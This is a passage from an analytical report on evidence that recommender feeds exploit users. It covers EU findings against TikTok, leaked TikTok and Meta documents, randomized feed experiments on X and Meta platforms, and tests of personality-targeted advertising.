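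The European Commission's February findings cover infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the personalised feed (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). The Commission accuses TikTok of disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It also considers the screen-time tools too easy to dismiss and says parental controls demand time and skill from parents. A TikTok spokesperson called this account of the platform "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026).

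On 6 November the European Commission challenged TikTok's recommender. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which the feed responds to interest in a kind of video by showing more of it, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. In the Commission's view, TikTok did not properly assess or effectively reduce this risk.

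*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that investigators obtained internal documents and data and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and specialists in system design. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, including some from trends such as "what I eat in a day". Officials argued that watching hundreds or thousands of such videos in a row damages people's well-being, even though a single one may be harmless. One official said the tests hadn't needed the exact algorithm.

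TikTok uses a technique it calls dispersion to try to avoid showing similar videos in succession, but the Commission found that it doesn't reduce repetition enough. Officials also said that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that pressing "not interested" stops working after a while. According to the press release, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), this is because the algorithm gives viewing time more weight than a user's choice to see less of something. The Commission therefore wants TikTok to rely more on what people explicitly ask for, stop using viewing time to recommend content, make its controls easier to use, and test the algorithm regularly.

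TikTok rejects these findings too. It calls the Commission's claims "fundamentally inaccurate" and says that users have direct control over what they see, according to AsiaOne's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026). TikTok can examine the evidence and reply in writing. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine the company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission is also investigating similar effects on Facebook and Instagram.

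The UCLA audit independently supports the Commission's point about viewing time. It seems to fit less well with a remark by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, that users cannot easily escape rabbit holes. The audit's avoidant accounts saw much less mental health content from the second day, but they had done only one day of searches by then. To test how easily users can escape, an auditor would have to let accounts engage with a subject for a week or more, then switch them to avoidance and count the days until their feeds matched those of accounts that had never engaged with it.

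The Commission may have done something like this, but it sensibly keeps its test methods secret so that platforms can't adapt to them. As a result, outside researchers can't check its classifier or its comparison accounts, and they can't tell much about the strength of the evidence from the number of videos alone. A breach also wouldn't necessarily establish exploitation, because TikTok could be in breach for failing to assess and reduce a risk even if nobody proved that a particular user's profile revealed a weakness or that the user regretted what they watched.

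### Company documents and trials

Internal documents can show what a company knew and what it tested. A TikTok document that became public in August 2026 is more useful to an assessor than the 2017 Facebook document, because it describes an experiment, whereas the Facebook document described only an ability to detect teenagers' moods.

*TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that TikTok changed its algorithm in 2021 to stop it flooding users with harmful content, but kept 10 per cent of American users, about 15 million people, on the old version. The test ran for up to a year, and TikTok wanted to know whether the safer feed made people use the app less. The 14-page document describing the test was first reported by Bloomberg and is still under a court seal.

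One member of the control group was Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York who died by suicide in February 2022. TikTok's reviewers examined the 7,563 videos he saw in his last two weeks and found that 73 per cent dealt with themes such as sadness or mental health struggles without breaking the company's rules, while almost 10 per cent broke them. They wrote that the measures against filter bubbles "did not take effect on this user by design".

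Companies routinely hold back a change from some users, and this is often the only reliable way to measure a safeguard's effect. The objections here are that the control group included minors, that the test lasted so long, and that it was meant to measure how much a safety change reduced engagement. *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026) reports that Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal asked TikTok to release the full review and explain why minors were in control groups. TikTok told Bloomberg that it continues to invest heavily in safety and in detecting content that breaks its rules.

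The document can't establish that the feed caused the death, since a person in despair may seek out such videos as well as be affected by them. It also can't establish that the safer version would have protected him. If dispersion worked as poorly in 2021 as the Commission says it does now, it might have changed his feed very little. TikTok could settle part of this with data from the experiment, which had millions of people in each group, by calculating how much the change reduced long runs of sad videos. A regulator should ask for that result before the one on engagement.

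For advertising, the most direct evidence comes from internal Meta documents that Reuters reported on in November 2025. According to Reuters, the documents noted that people who click on scam advertisements are likely to see more of them, because the system personalises advertisements by interest. Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems calculated at least a 95 per cent certainty of fraud, and it charged higher prices to suspected scammers below that threshold. A Meta spokesman said the documents gave a selective and distorted view of the company's approach.

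This comes closer to exploitation than the TikTok evidence does, because clicking on a scam may reveal that someone is easy to deceive, and hardly anybody would endorse being defrauded. The price penalty works like the quality term in the advertising auction, but it also means that Meta earns more from a suspect advertisement that still wins. Clicks do not show whether users lost money, so an assessor would need records of which users did, and of whether personalisation sent them advertisements that a feed without profiles would not have.

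A trial can make such records public, but a settlement can prevent that. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states that it had deliberately designed addictive features and hidden the harm to young people. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the deal ended a federal trial in California in its second week, before Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, could testify. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had begun testifying and had defended the company's record on child safety.

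The settlement includes a hard cap on children's daily use, a ban on notifications during school hours, age checks, and stricter controls on content about eating disorders and self-harm. These terms may help, but the jury never decided whether the states' allegations were true, and the settlement amount doesn't establish how the recommender treats vulnerable users.

### Meeting the metric without reducing harm

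TikTok's risk assessment shows how a company can report progress on a number that has little to do with the problem. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines the 2025 version, in which TikTok acknowledges that repeatedly viewing what it calls "Concentrated Content" can harm well-being even when every video complies with its rules. TikTok rated the risk from a group of engagement problems, including this one, as medium-high before safeguards and medium after them.

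To support the lower rating, TikTok cited its removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion is meant for videos that don't break the rules, so removals don't measure whether it works. Isola found that TikTok reported how many people had adopted the tools that users operate themselves, but not how their feeds changed. The company also doesn't disclose how much repetition dispersion allows.

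The figures from Chase Nasca's account show how much a platform's removal record can differ from what a user sees. If TikTok had removed every video that broke its rules without replacing any, a report on removals would have shown complete success, but the share of videos dealing with sadness and similar themes would have risen from 73 per cent to about 81 per cent.

Counting how often people use a control can be just as misleading. If the effect of "not interested" wears off, as the Commission says, a frustrated user will keep pressing it, and the count will rise because the button doesn't work.

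A rule that limits repetition can also fail. A platform that promises never to show more than three similar videos in a row could insert a cooking video after every third video about sadness, and three quarters of the feed would still be about sadness. If the system treats loneliness, heartbreak and grief as separate topics, it could keep the promise by rotating among them and showing nothing else.

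Average exposure across all users hides the people who matter most in an audit for exploitation. Suppose that, of 1,000 users, 990 get feeds with 1 per cent distressing videos and ten get feeds with 80 per cent. The average share is 1.79 per cent. If the platform halves the share for the 990 and changes nothing for the ten, the average falls by more than a quarter, to about 1.3 per cent.

A platform can also tune its system to the test. An account that is one day old, searches for two known phrases and spends seven seconds on every video is easy to recognise. Tuning can happen even if nobody intends to cheat, because engineers who know the test phrases will naturally fix the results for those phrases first. An auditor can publish the method and classifier scores after each round, then use different phrases and accounts for the next one. Outsiders would be able to check more than the Commission's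 secrecy allows, without the next test being revealed in advance.

Dittmer argues that the DSA puts regulators at a disadvantage because it relies on companies' own risk reports without setting clear standards. He or she wants binding design rules that require companies to prove safety with specific evidence. For repeated exposure, that evidence could include the share of distressing videos each user sees per week and the longest run of them, reported both on average and for the most exposed 1 per cent. An outside classifier should produce these figures from a random sample. The company should compare them with figures for a group that didn't get the safeguard, provided the group is small, the test is brief and minors are excluded.

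Even that measure could mislead if the regulator tracked only the total. A platform could meet a target for less mental health content by hiding the subject altogether, including the advice that half of the UCLA accounts had searched for. The regulator therefore has to count supportive and harmful videos separately, but the UCLA classifier, with F1 scores of about 64 per cent for each, isn't yet accurate enough for this.

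## Measuring whether a feed changes attitudes and behaviour

The third condition is that what a person sees changes what they think or do. Evidence for this has to come from people, not artificial accounts.

Comparing people's feeds with their views is not enough to show that the feeds changed those views. Suppose 60 per cent of users with mostly conservative feeds oppose aid to Ukraine, compared with 30 per cent of other users. The posts may have persuaded the users with conservative feeds. Those users may also have followed conservative accounts because they already opposed the aid, or the system may have inferred their politics from their clicks and chosen posts to match. These explanations are harder to separate when the profile is accurate, because the posts then more closely match opinions the user already had.

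Random assignment solves this problem. If chance decides who gets which feed, the groups start out alike on average in age, politics, temperament and even traits nobody measured. A later difference too large to be due to chance then comes from the feed. Researchers usually compare people by the feed they were assigned, even if they switched back, because people who switch may differ from those who don't.

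### Turning X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment run without X's cooperation. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between the algorithmic For You feed and a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. The polling company YouGov recruited American adults who used X at least several times a month, and the researchers paid them a few dollars to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. The main sample is the 4,965 people who completed the final survey. About 85 per cent of participants said they had kept to the assigned feed always or most of the time.

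Before the experiment, 76 per cent of participants had used the algorithmic feed and 24 per cent the chronological one. Random assignment therefore made it possible to measure the effect of turning the algorithm on among people who started with the chronological feed, and of turning it off among the rest. The figures are percentages, and the differences are in percentage points, calculated before rounding.

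| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Turned algorithm on | Difference (95% interval) | Stayed algorithmic | Turned algorithm off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | 37.8 | 42.5 | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | 43.3 | 44.3 | +0.9 |
| Finds Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | 23.4 | 22.4 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Zelensky | 33.4 | 40.9 | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | 41.0 | 40.2 | −0.8 |
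| Uses X no less than before | 76.8 | 82.1 | +5.2 (0.7 to 9.7) | 80.5 | 78.9 | −1.6 |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | +3.7 (0.5 to 7.0) | 9.8 | 10.0 | +0.2 |

The policy priorities were issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. The question about investigations was about the criminal cases against Donald Trump. Volodymyr Zelensky is the president of Ukraine. None of the differences in the last column is statistically significant.

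The effects of turning the algorithm on are less certain than they appear from the headline figures. Only 1,206 people started with the chronological feed, and several intervals come close to zero. To avoid picking out chance results, Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index. Turning the algorithm on moved this index 0.12 SD in the conservative direction (95 per cent interval 0.04 to 0.21), enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 55th.

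Partisanship and affective polarisation (the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one) did not change in either comparison. The combined measure moved by −0.004 SD when the algorithm was turned on and by 0.002 SD when it was turned off. People did change their views on some current issues. This change seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably.

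The difference between the two groups is fairly clear. Turning the algorithm off moved the index of attitudes by 0.02 SD, and the reported p-value of 0.45 implies an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06, which excludes the −0.12 expected from a full reversal. This comparison is needed because a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another don't by themselves show that the groups differ.

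### Accounts that people keep following

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm shows someone a post from an account they don't follow, and the person follows it. They still follow that account after the algorithm is turned off, so its posts keep appearing in their chronological feed.

A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see with the chronological and algorithmic settings. Conservative posts made up 14.6 per cent of the chronological feed and 17.1 per cent of the algorithmic one, while the share of liberal posts was only slightly higher in the algorithmic feed, at 33.0 per cent compared with 32.0. The algorithmic feed also had more posts by political activists (27.3 per cent, compared with 21.5) and fewer by news organisations (11.3 per cent, compared with 26.7). People who turned the algorithm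 on then followed a larger number of conservative activists, by 0.18 SD (0.05 to 0.32), but not a larger number of liberal accounts.

The researchers also looked at what these people's chronological feeds would contain after the seven weeks. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher (2.6 to 15.5) than in the group that had stayed on the chronological feed. Since a chronological feed reflects whom someone follows, this is good evidence of a lasting change in behaviour, and it doesn't rely on survey answers.

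The table also fits this account. After seven weeks, people who had turned the algorithm on held much the same views as people who had used it all along. For example, 40.9 per cent of the first group and 41.0 per cent of the second lacked a positive view of Zelensky. But people had chosen their original feeds. Those who preferred chronological order were slightly older, more educated and more frequent users, and the algorithm might affect them differently. Reweighting the groups to match on these characteristics did not remove the asymmetry, though Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could still contribute.

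The researchers also didn't assign the follows at random, so they can't show how much of the change in opinion came through the newly followed accounts. Someone might follow an activist because their own opinion has already changed. To test the effect of the follows directly, researchers could turn the algorithm on for everyone, later hide the newly followed accounts from a random half, and see whether that half's views moved back.

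Gauthier and colleagues find further support in experiments that paid people to leave a platform, which also removes the accounts they follow. In one from 2018, leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation. Cunningham (2023) doubts that interpretation. The item in the polarisation measure that changed most was how often people recalled news that helped them understand their own party's view compared with the other party's. Without that item, the effect halves and is no longer statistically significant, and neither measure of affective polarisation changed significantly. The experiment shows that people who left Facebook saw different news, but it is weaker evidence that they felt differently about their opponents.

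### What the null results on Facebook and Instagram rule out

The largest test of turning off a feed algorithm took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election. For three months, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave randomly chosen users a feed that showed the newest posts first (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) reports samples of about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram.

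*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that the chronological feed raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources on Facebook by more than two-thirds and cut uncivil content by almost half. The share of content from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7 to 48.1 per cent. People spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram, but 36 per cent more on TikTok and 20 per cent more on YouTube, so some of them replaced one algorithmic feed with another.

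Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on affective polarisation, polarisation over issues, political knowledge or other key attitudes. Cunningham calculates that the intervals for affective polarisation extended about 0.03 SD on either side of zero, which rules out all but a very small average effect of this change, over this period, on the people who took part. This result agrees with the X experiment, in which turning the algorithm off also left affective polarisation unchanged. The Meta experiment didn't switch any existing users of a chronological feed to the algorithmic one, so it couldn't have detected the effect Gauthier and colleagues found.

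Cunningham also warns against generalising the result to social media as a whole. The surveys came about six weeks into the experiment on average, the participants' friends kept their usual feeds, and Facebook had already reduced partisan content. Allowing for such differences, Cunningham roughly estimates that the nationwide effect could be 10 or 20 times larger, or 0.3 to 0.6 SD instead of 0.03 SD. Affective polarisation in the United States has risen by about 1.1 SD in 40 years. Cunningham nevertheless doubts that social media caused most of this rise, because the rise began two decades before social media existed and was strong among people who were not online.

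The comparison feed also changed during the experiment. Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm around the election, partly to reduce voter-fraud misinformation. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) used other Meta data to estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 per cent in that period. Guess and colleagues had reported 40.9 per cent less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one.

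The two figures allow a rough correction. If the chronological feed had 100 units of untrustworthy content, the algorithmic feed had 59. Without the 24 per cent cut, it would have had about 78, so the ordinary algorithm would still have shown less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, but 22 per cent less rather than 41. The correction is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the dates don't match exactly. An assessor should ask a platform for a record of every change to the ranking during an experiment, including changes made for good reasons.

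### Changing one kind of content

Switching a feed to chronological order changes thousands of posts at once, and some of their effects may cancel out. In the Meta experiment, people saw less incivility but more content from untrustworthy sources. Other researchers have therefore kept the feed's usual ranking and changed only one kind of post.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; final version in *Science*, 2025) tested whether changing a feed changes attitudes, using X in the summer of 2024. A browser extension sent each participant's For You feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight features, such as hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. A post with at least four of these features counted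 as hostile. The extension left the feed unchanged for three days, then rearranged it for seven.

In one experiment, the researchers moved hostile posts far down the feed for a random half of 727 participants. In the other, they added hostile posts that matched the reader's own politics for a random half of 529 participants. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

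| Change relative to the control group | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, day after the experiment | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth, asked within the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Anger, asked within the feed | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |
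| Sadness, asked within the feed | −3.68 (−6.42 to −0.94) | +4.38 (1.00 to 7.76) |

Piccardi and colleagues say the changes in warmth after the experiment were about as large as three years of the national trend in affective polarisation. The effects on anger and sadness had disappeared by the final survey. Most participants (74 per cent) noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were less likely to be giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

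One experiment removed almost all hostile posts and the other increased exposure to them by less than a quarter, yet feelings changed by about the same amount in both. The inserted posts may have been especially prominent, or one of the true effects may be much smaller than its estimate, since both intervals for the final survey nearly reach zero. The participants also had more political feeds than many users because the researchers required at least 5 per cent political content. The study took place during an election campaign.

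Milli and colleagues cited this experiment as evidence that demoting hostile posts need not reduce engagement, but the detailed figures make that conclusion less secure. When hostile posts were moved down, people liked 4.15 per cent of posts, compared with 4.96 per cent in the control group, and reposted 0.46 per cent, compared with 0.74 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out losing a sixth of likes, which would matter to a platform.

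Researchers working with Meta ran larger experiments that each reduced one kind of content, and they found no measurable effect on attitudes. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan and colleagues describe an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users. In the treated group's feeds, Facebook ranked content lower if it came from friends, groups or pages whose predicted politics matched the user's own. Iyer reports that this cut exposure to like-minded sources by about a third and had no measurable effect on eight attitudes registered in advance. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) describes a cut of about 70 per cent in content from sources that repeatedly publish misinformation, which also had no measurable effect on attitudes.

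These null results are compatible with the effect on X. Like-minded sources post holiday photographs as well as attacks on opponents, so demoting them is an imprecise way to reduce hostility. Most people already saw little from untrustworthy sources, because exposure was concentrated among a few users. A 70 per cent cut was therefore a small change for the average participant, and an effect on the most exposed users could be undetectable in the average result.

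UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) notes that the participants were volunteers, that 12 of the 2026 study's 30 authors are current or former Meta employees, and that every measurement came from Meta's own systems. The lead academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over the text. A larger problem is that the results from 2020 may not describe Meta's platforms now, because the company ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025.

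### Narrower recommendations, same opinions

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested narrowing more directly in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* by building a copy of YouTube. They recruited 8,883 Americans for four experiments. In the first three, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then repeatedly chose the next from four recommendations, watching up to five videos in all. A random half were shown two recommendations that shared the political direction of the video they had just watched and two that opposed it. The rest were shown three that shared it and one that opposed it.

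Compared with the balanced system, the slanted system raised the share of liberal videos in liberals' choices by 6 percentage points and lowered it in conservatives' choices by 12 points. People's opinions, measured on an index from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), hardly changed. The two exceptions were in the third experiment, where opinions shifted by 0.03 among conservatives and by 0.05 among moderates whose first video was conservative.

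The experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04, depending on the sample. A shift of 0.04 would result if 16 per cent of people moved one step on every five-point question. Liu and colleagues did detect opinion change in the slanted system, where moderates who started with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one. In the fourth experiment, participants watched a fixed series of videos about the minimum wage, and a series that grew more extreme had no more effect than one that didn't.

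An average session lasted 23 minutes, which is long for a laboratory study of persuasion but very short compared with years of watching YouTube. Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects from long exposure or in a small, susceptible group. The most important limitation for an assessor is that the recommendations depended only on the last video, not on anyone's watch history. The experiments therefore tested the effect of a slanted supply of videos, not of recommendations based on a profile.

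### Changes in taste

Political attitudes may be among the harder preferences to change, and recommenders usually suggest things like films, songs and shoes. Many services have shown users a predicted rating, such as "4.5 stars for you". In *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) tested whether seeing this number changes how people rate an item after watching it. They ran three laboratory experiments, two of them with television programmes, and describe the result as anchoring, meaning that people's own estimates move towards a number they have just seen.

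Anchoring can corrupt the profile as well as the rating. Suppose a viewer would privately give a programme 3 stars, the service displays a prediction of 4.5, and the viewer's rating moves a fifth of the way towards it, to 3.3. The service records 3.3 as the viewer's taste. Its prediction error also appears to be 1.2 stars instead of 1.5, because the prediction influenced the rating used to check it.

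In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues found that predicted ratings biased people's own ratings less when shown as graphics than as numbers, but no design removed the bias. Part of the effect arose because people saw the prediction and gave their own rating on the same scale. This suggests that some of the change in ratings may reflect how people use the scale rather than how much they enjoyed the programme. A change in what they choose to watch next would be better evidence of a change in taste.

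An average rating from other customers can anchor people's own ratings, just as a personalized prediction can. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues therefore compared the two in *Understanding effects of personalized vs. aggregate ratings on user preferences*. An audit could usefully make the same comparison, because if "4.5 stars for you" and "4.5 stars from everyone" shift ratings equally, the profile's content did not cause the shift.

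Field tests rarely measure whether a feed changes people's tastes. The live tests at Google and Kuaishou recorded viewing while the new system was running, when people might have watched more pottery videos because they were easier to find. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Haroon and colleagues with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users. Steering the recommendation algorithm towards balanced news increased how much news people watched, but prompting the people themselves did not. The extra news had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

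To test whether recommendations change taste, a music service could recommend jazz to a random half of its listeners for a month, then give both halves identical recommendations and count how often each half searched for jazz by name. If the service instead returned to personalised recommendations after the month, the jazz in the first half's profiles would lead the system to keep recommending it, and the service could mistake the effect of those continued recommendations for a lasting change in taste.

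### Isolating the profile

None of the feed experiments isolates the effect of the profile. On X, switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed changed three things at once: the feed could include posts from accounts the person didn't follow, it ranked posts by predicted engagement instead of recency, and it used the person's profile. Any of these, alone or in combination, could have caused the shift in opinion. X might have shown everyone the same popular conservative activists, in which case the algorithm would have influenced people without exploiting anything it had inferred about them.

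The content data offer some evidence that the algorithm responded to individual readers, but they don't settle the question. The algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4 to 9.3 per cent for Democrats and from 52.4 to 54.2 per cent for Republicans and independents. An increase in both groups need not depend on the profile. However, the algorithm boosted posts by activists more when they were on the reader's own side, which suggests that it was responding to the individual.

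Piccardi and colleagues come closer to isolating a cause, because they demoted hostile posts while X's pool, objective and profiles stayed in place. But their experiment isolates the effect of a kind of content rather than of the profiles. Nyhan's experiment used an inferred trait, the user's predicted politics, to demote matching sources, but did not remove that trait from the system. *Putting 'filter bubble' effects to the test*, which reports experiments on ideology-based news recommendation in Germany and the United States, describes the causal role of such filtering in polarisation as still unanswered.

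To isolate the profile's effect, an experiment would keep the same pool of items and the same objective, and switch only the profile on or off. Suppose the objective is the predicted probability that a user finishes a video. For a bereaved user, the system predicts 0.7 for a video about grief and 0.5 for a cooking lesson. The average predictions across all users are 0.2 and 0.5. The system ranks the grief video first when the profile is on, but when the profile is off it ranks by the averages and puts the cooking lesson first. If researchers randomly assigned many bereaved people to the two versions, a later difference between the groups would be due to the profile.

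Systems such as X's use the profile to search for candidate posts as well as to rank them, so both groups would have to draw on one pool that the platform had assembled without the profile. To measure how much the search contributes, the platform could run four groups, one for each combination of the profile being on or off in the search and on or off in the ranking.

Another group could receive feeds based on a randomly chosen stranger's profile. Personalised feeds tend to concentrate on a few subjects, and that concentration might itself affect people. A stranger's profile would produce an equally concentrated feed, but on subjects not matched to the user. If attitudes or behaviour changed only among people whose feeds used their own profiles, the match between profile and person would be the likely cause.

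If a feed has already changed its regular users, turning off the profile may have no measurable effect, just as turning off the algorithm had none on X. Researchers should therefore include new accounts, split them into two groups from the first day, and let profiles build up in only one group.

The number of participants depends on the size of the effect. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting it by the usual standard, each group needs roughly

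n = 15.7 / d²

people, where d is the effect in SD. An effect of 0.12 SD requires about 1,100 people in each group, and an effect of 0.03 SD about 17,400. Suppose, however, that a profile harms only the 1 per cent of users who are vulnerable in some way, by 0.3 SD. The average effect over all users is then 0.003 SD, and a general experiment would need about 1.7 million people in each group to find it. An experiment that recruited only vulnerable users would need about 175. The null results on Facebook, Instagram and the copy of YouTube are therefore weak evidence about exploitation, which by definition concerns people with a particular weakness.

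Researchers running such an experiment would also have to ask participants what they thought of the outcome. A conservative shift on policy priorities isn't evidence of a weakness in the people who shifted, and many of them might stand by their new views. At the end, the researchers could show each person a sample of the posts the profile had added to their feed, mixed with posts it hadn't added, and ask which ones they would rather not have seen.

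Even a perfect experiment on individuals would not measure what happens when everyone's feed changes. Milli and colleagues note that ranking can alter what people post, since they learn what the system rewards. Both groups in an ordinary experiment see the resulting posts, so comparing the groups misses this effect. To measure it, a platform would have to turn profiles off for whole countries or language communities and compare them with similar ones where profiles stayed on.

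## Measuring what tailoring a message to a profile adds

The feed experiments couldn't show how much the profile contributed. This is easier to measure for a single message, because researchers can prepare several versions and randomly assign readers to them. They have done this with advertisements, political arguments, charity appeals and chatbot conversations. The results seem to conflict, partly because the studies didn't all compare tailored messages with the same alternative.

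### Matched, mismatched and generic messages

Suppose half of a charity's audience is outgoing and half is reserved. The charity has one message written for outgoing people, one for reserved people, and two generic messages. The table shows how many percentage points each message would add to support for the charity's cause.

| Message | Outgoing people | Reserved people | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
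| Written for outgoing people | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Written for reserved people | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Weak generic message | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Strong generic message | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

If everyone gets the message written for their own group, support rises by 4 points. That is four times the effect of the weak generic message and twice the effect of giving everyone the wrong version. But the strong generic message would raise support by 3.8 points without any profile, so tailoring adds only 0.2 points, or about 5 per cent. The charity could truthfully report any of these comparisons, but only the last one measures what the profile contributed.

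In general:

gain from tailoring = average effect of each person's best message − average effect of the best single message

Tailoring adds nothing if one message works best for everyone, even if some people are much easier to persuade than others. Suppose message A moves older people by 6 points and younger people by 2, while message B moves them by 5 and 1. Message A works better for both groups, so knowing a reader's age doesn't help the sender choose between them.

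If the same writers put the same effort into a matched message and a deliberately mismatched one, a difference in effect shows that the fit with the reader matters, but not whether matching helped or mismatching hurt. In the example, matched messages beat mismatched ones by 2 points, but 1.8 of those points come from the mismatched messages doing worse than the strong generic one.

Researchers should also choose the best single message with one group of people and measure its effect on another, because the top score among 20 tested messages is probably inflated a little by luck.

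Comparing tailored messages with a random message is a weaker test than comparing them with the best single message. Harukawa (2021) trained an algorithm to choose among five real advertisements against Joe Biden. Among voters without a party allegiance who had not yet voted, its choices raised dislike of Biden by 8.7 points more than a random advertisement did. Showing everyone the best of the five might have achieved much of that gain.

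### Personality and advertising on Facebook

The best-known field evidence comes from *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017), which reports on three advertising campaigns that together reached more than 3.5 million people. Facebook didn't let advertisers select users by personality, so the researchers selected them by their Likes. They used a database of millions of people's Likes and personality questionnaires to find Likes typical of high or low scorers on a trait. Each person's profile was therefore inferred from a single Like, such as one for the science-fiction series *Stargate*, which was a sign of introversion.

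One campaign advertised a British beauty retailer to women for seven days. Introverts and extraverts each saw advertisements designed either for introverts or for extraverts. The campaign reached 3.1 million people and led to 390 purchases. The table gives purchases per 100,000 people reached, calculated from the published counts.

| Audience | Advertisements for introverts | Advertisements for extraverts |
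|---|---|---|
| Introverts | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Extraverts | 11.4 | 14.4 |

Women were 1.54 times as likely to buy after seeing an advertisement that matched their profile as after seeing one that didn't, although they were no more likely to click. Matching raised purchases from about 10 to about 15 per 100,000 women.

The campaign had no generic advertisement, so the advertisements for introverts, which did better overall, can serve as the best single choice. Showing them to everyone would have produced roughly 13.6 purchases per 100,000, compared with 15.1 for matching. Against that baseline, the gain from matching is 11 per cent instead of 54. This gain depends on the difference between 117 and 90 purchases among extraverts, which could be due to chance.

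A campaign for a crossword app tailored its advertisements to openness to experience, the trait of preferring novelty to convention. Among people low in openness, 0.96 per cent installed the app after seeing the advertisement meant for them, compared with 0.41 per cent after seeing the one meant for people high in openness. People high in openness installed it slightly less often after seeing the advertisement meant for them (0.48 per cent) than after seeing the other (0.54 per cent). Matched advertisements led to a higher install rate overall than mismatched ones, but the company would have done at least as well by showing everybody the advertisement for people low in openness.

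The last campaign did include a generic message. It promoted a mobile game to players of similar games, who were introverted on average, and compared the company's usual text with one written for introverts. Of the people reached, 0.32 per cent installed the game after the usual text and 0.37 per cent after the introvert text. The new text might have been a better advertisement for anyone, though Matz and colleagues offer further evidence that this isn't the whole explanation.

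Another objection is that the advertisements may have reached different kinds of people. The researchers chose the audiences, but Facebook's delivery system chose who within them saw each advertisement, favouring those it expected to respond. Suppose 2 per cent of keen shoppers and 0.5 per cent of other people buy after seeing either of two advertisements. If keen shoppers make up 40 per cent of the people who see the first and 20 per cent of those who see the second, the purchase rates will be 1.1 and 0.8 per cent. The first will look 38 per cent better even though the wording made no difference.

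Braun and Schwartz (2024) analyse this problem, known as divergent delivery, and explain that platforms have no incentive to let advertisers separate the effect of an advertisement's content from the algorithm's choice of users. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025) summarises work on the problem, including a demonstration in a live test. It advises advertisers to keep using the platforms' comparison tools if they only want to predict which advertisement will do best under the same conditions. To learn why one did better, an assessor needs a stricter test that randomly assigns people to messages and delivers every message in the same way.

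In the crossword campaign, the advertisement for people high in openness reached 29,277 people in its intended audience but 8,926 in the other, while the advertisement for people low in openness reached 18,210 and 27,763. These uneven numbers give some reason for concern that the people reached differed in other ways, but don't prove it. The results held after Matz and colleagues adjusted for age and gender, but the delivery system may have selected on other characteristics.

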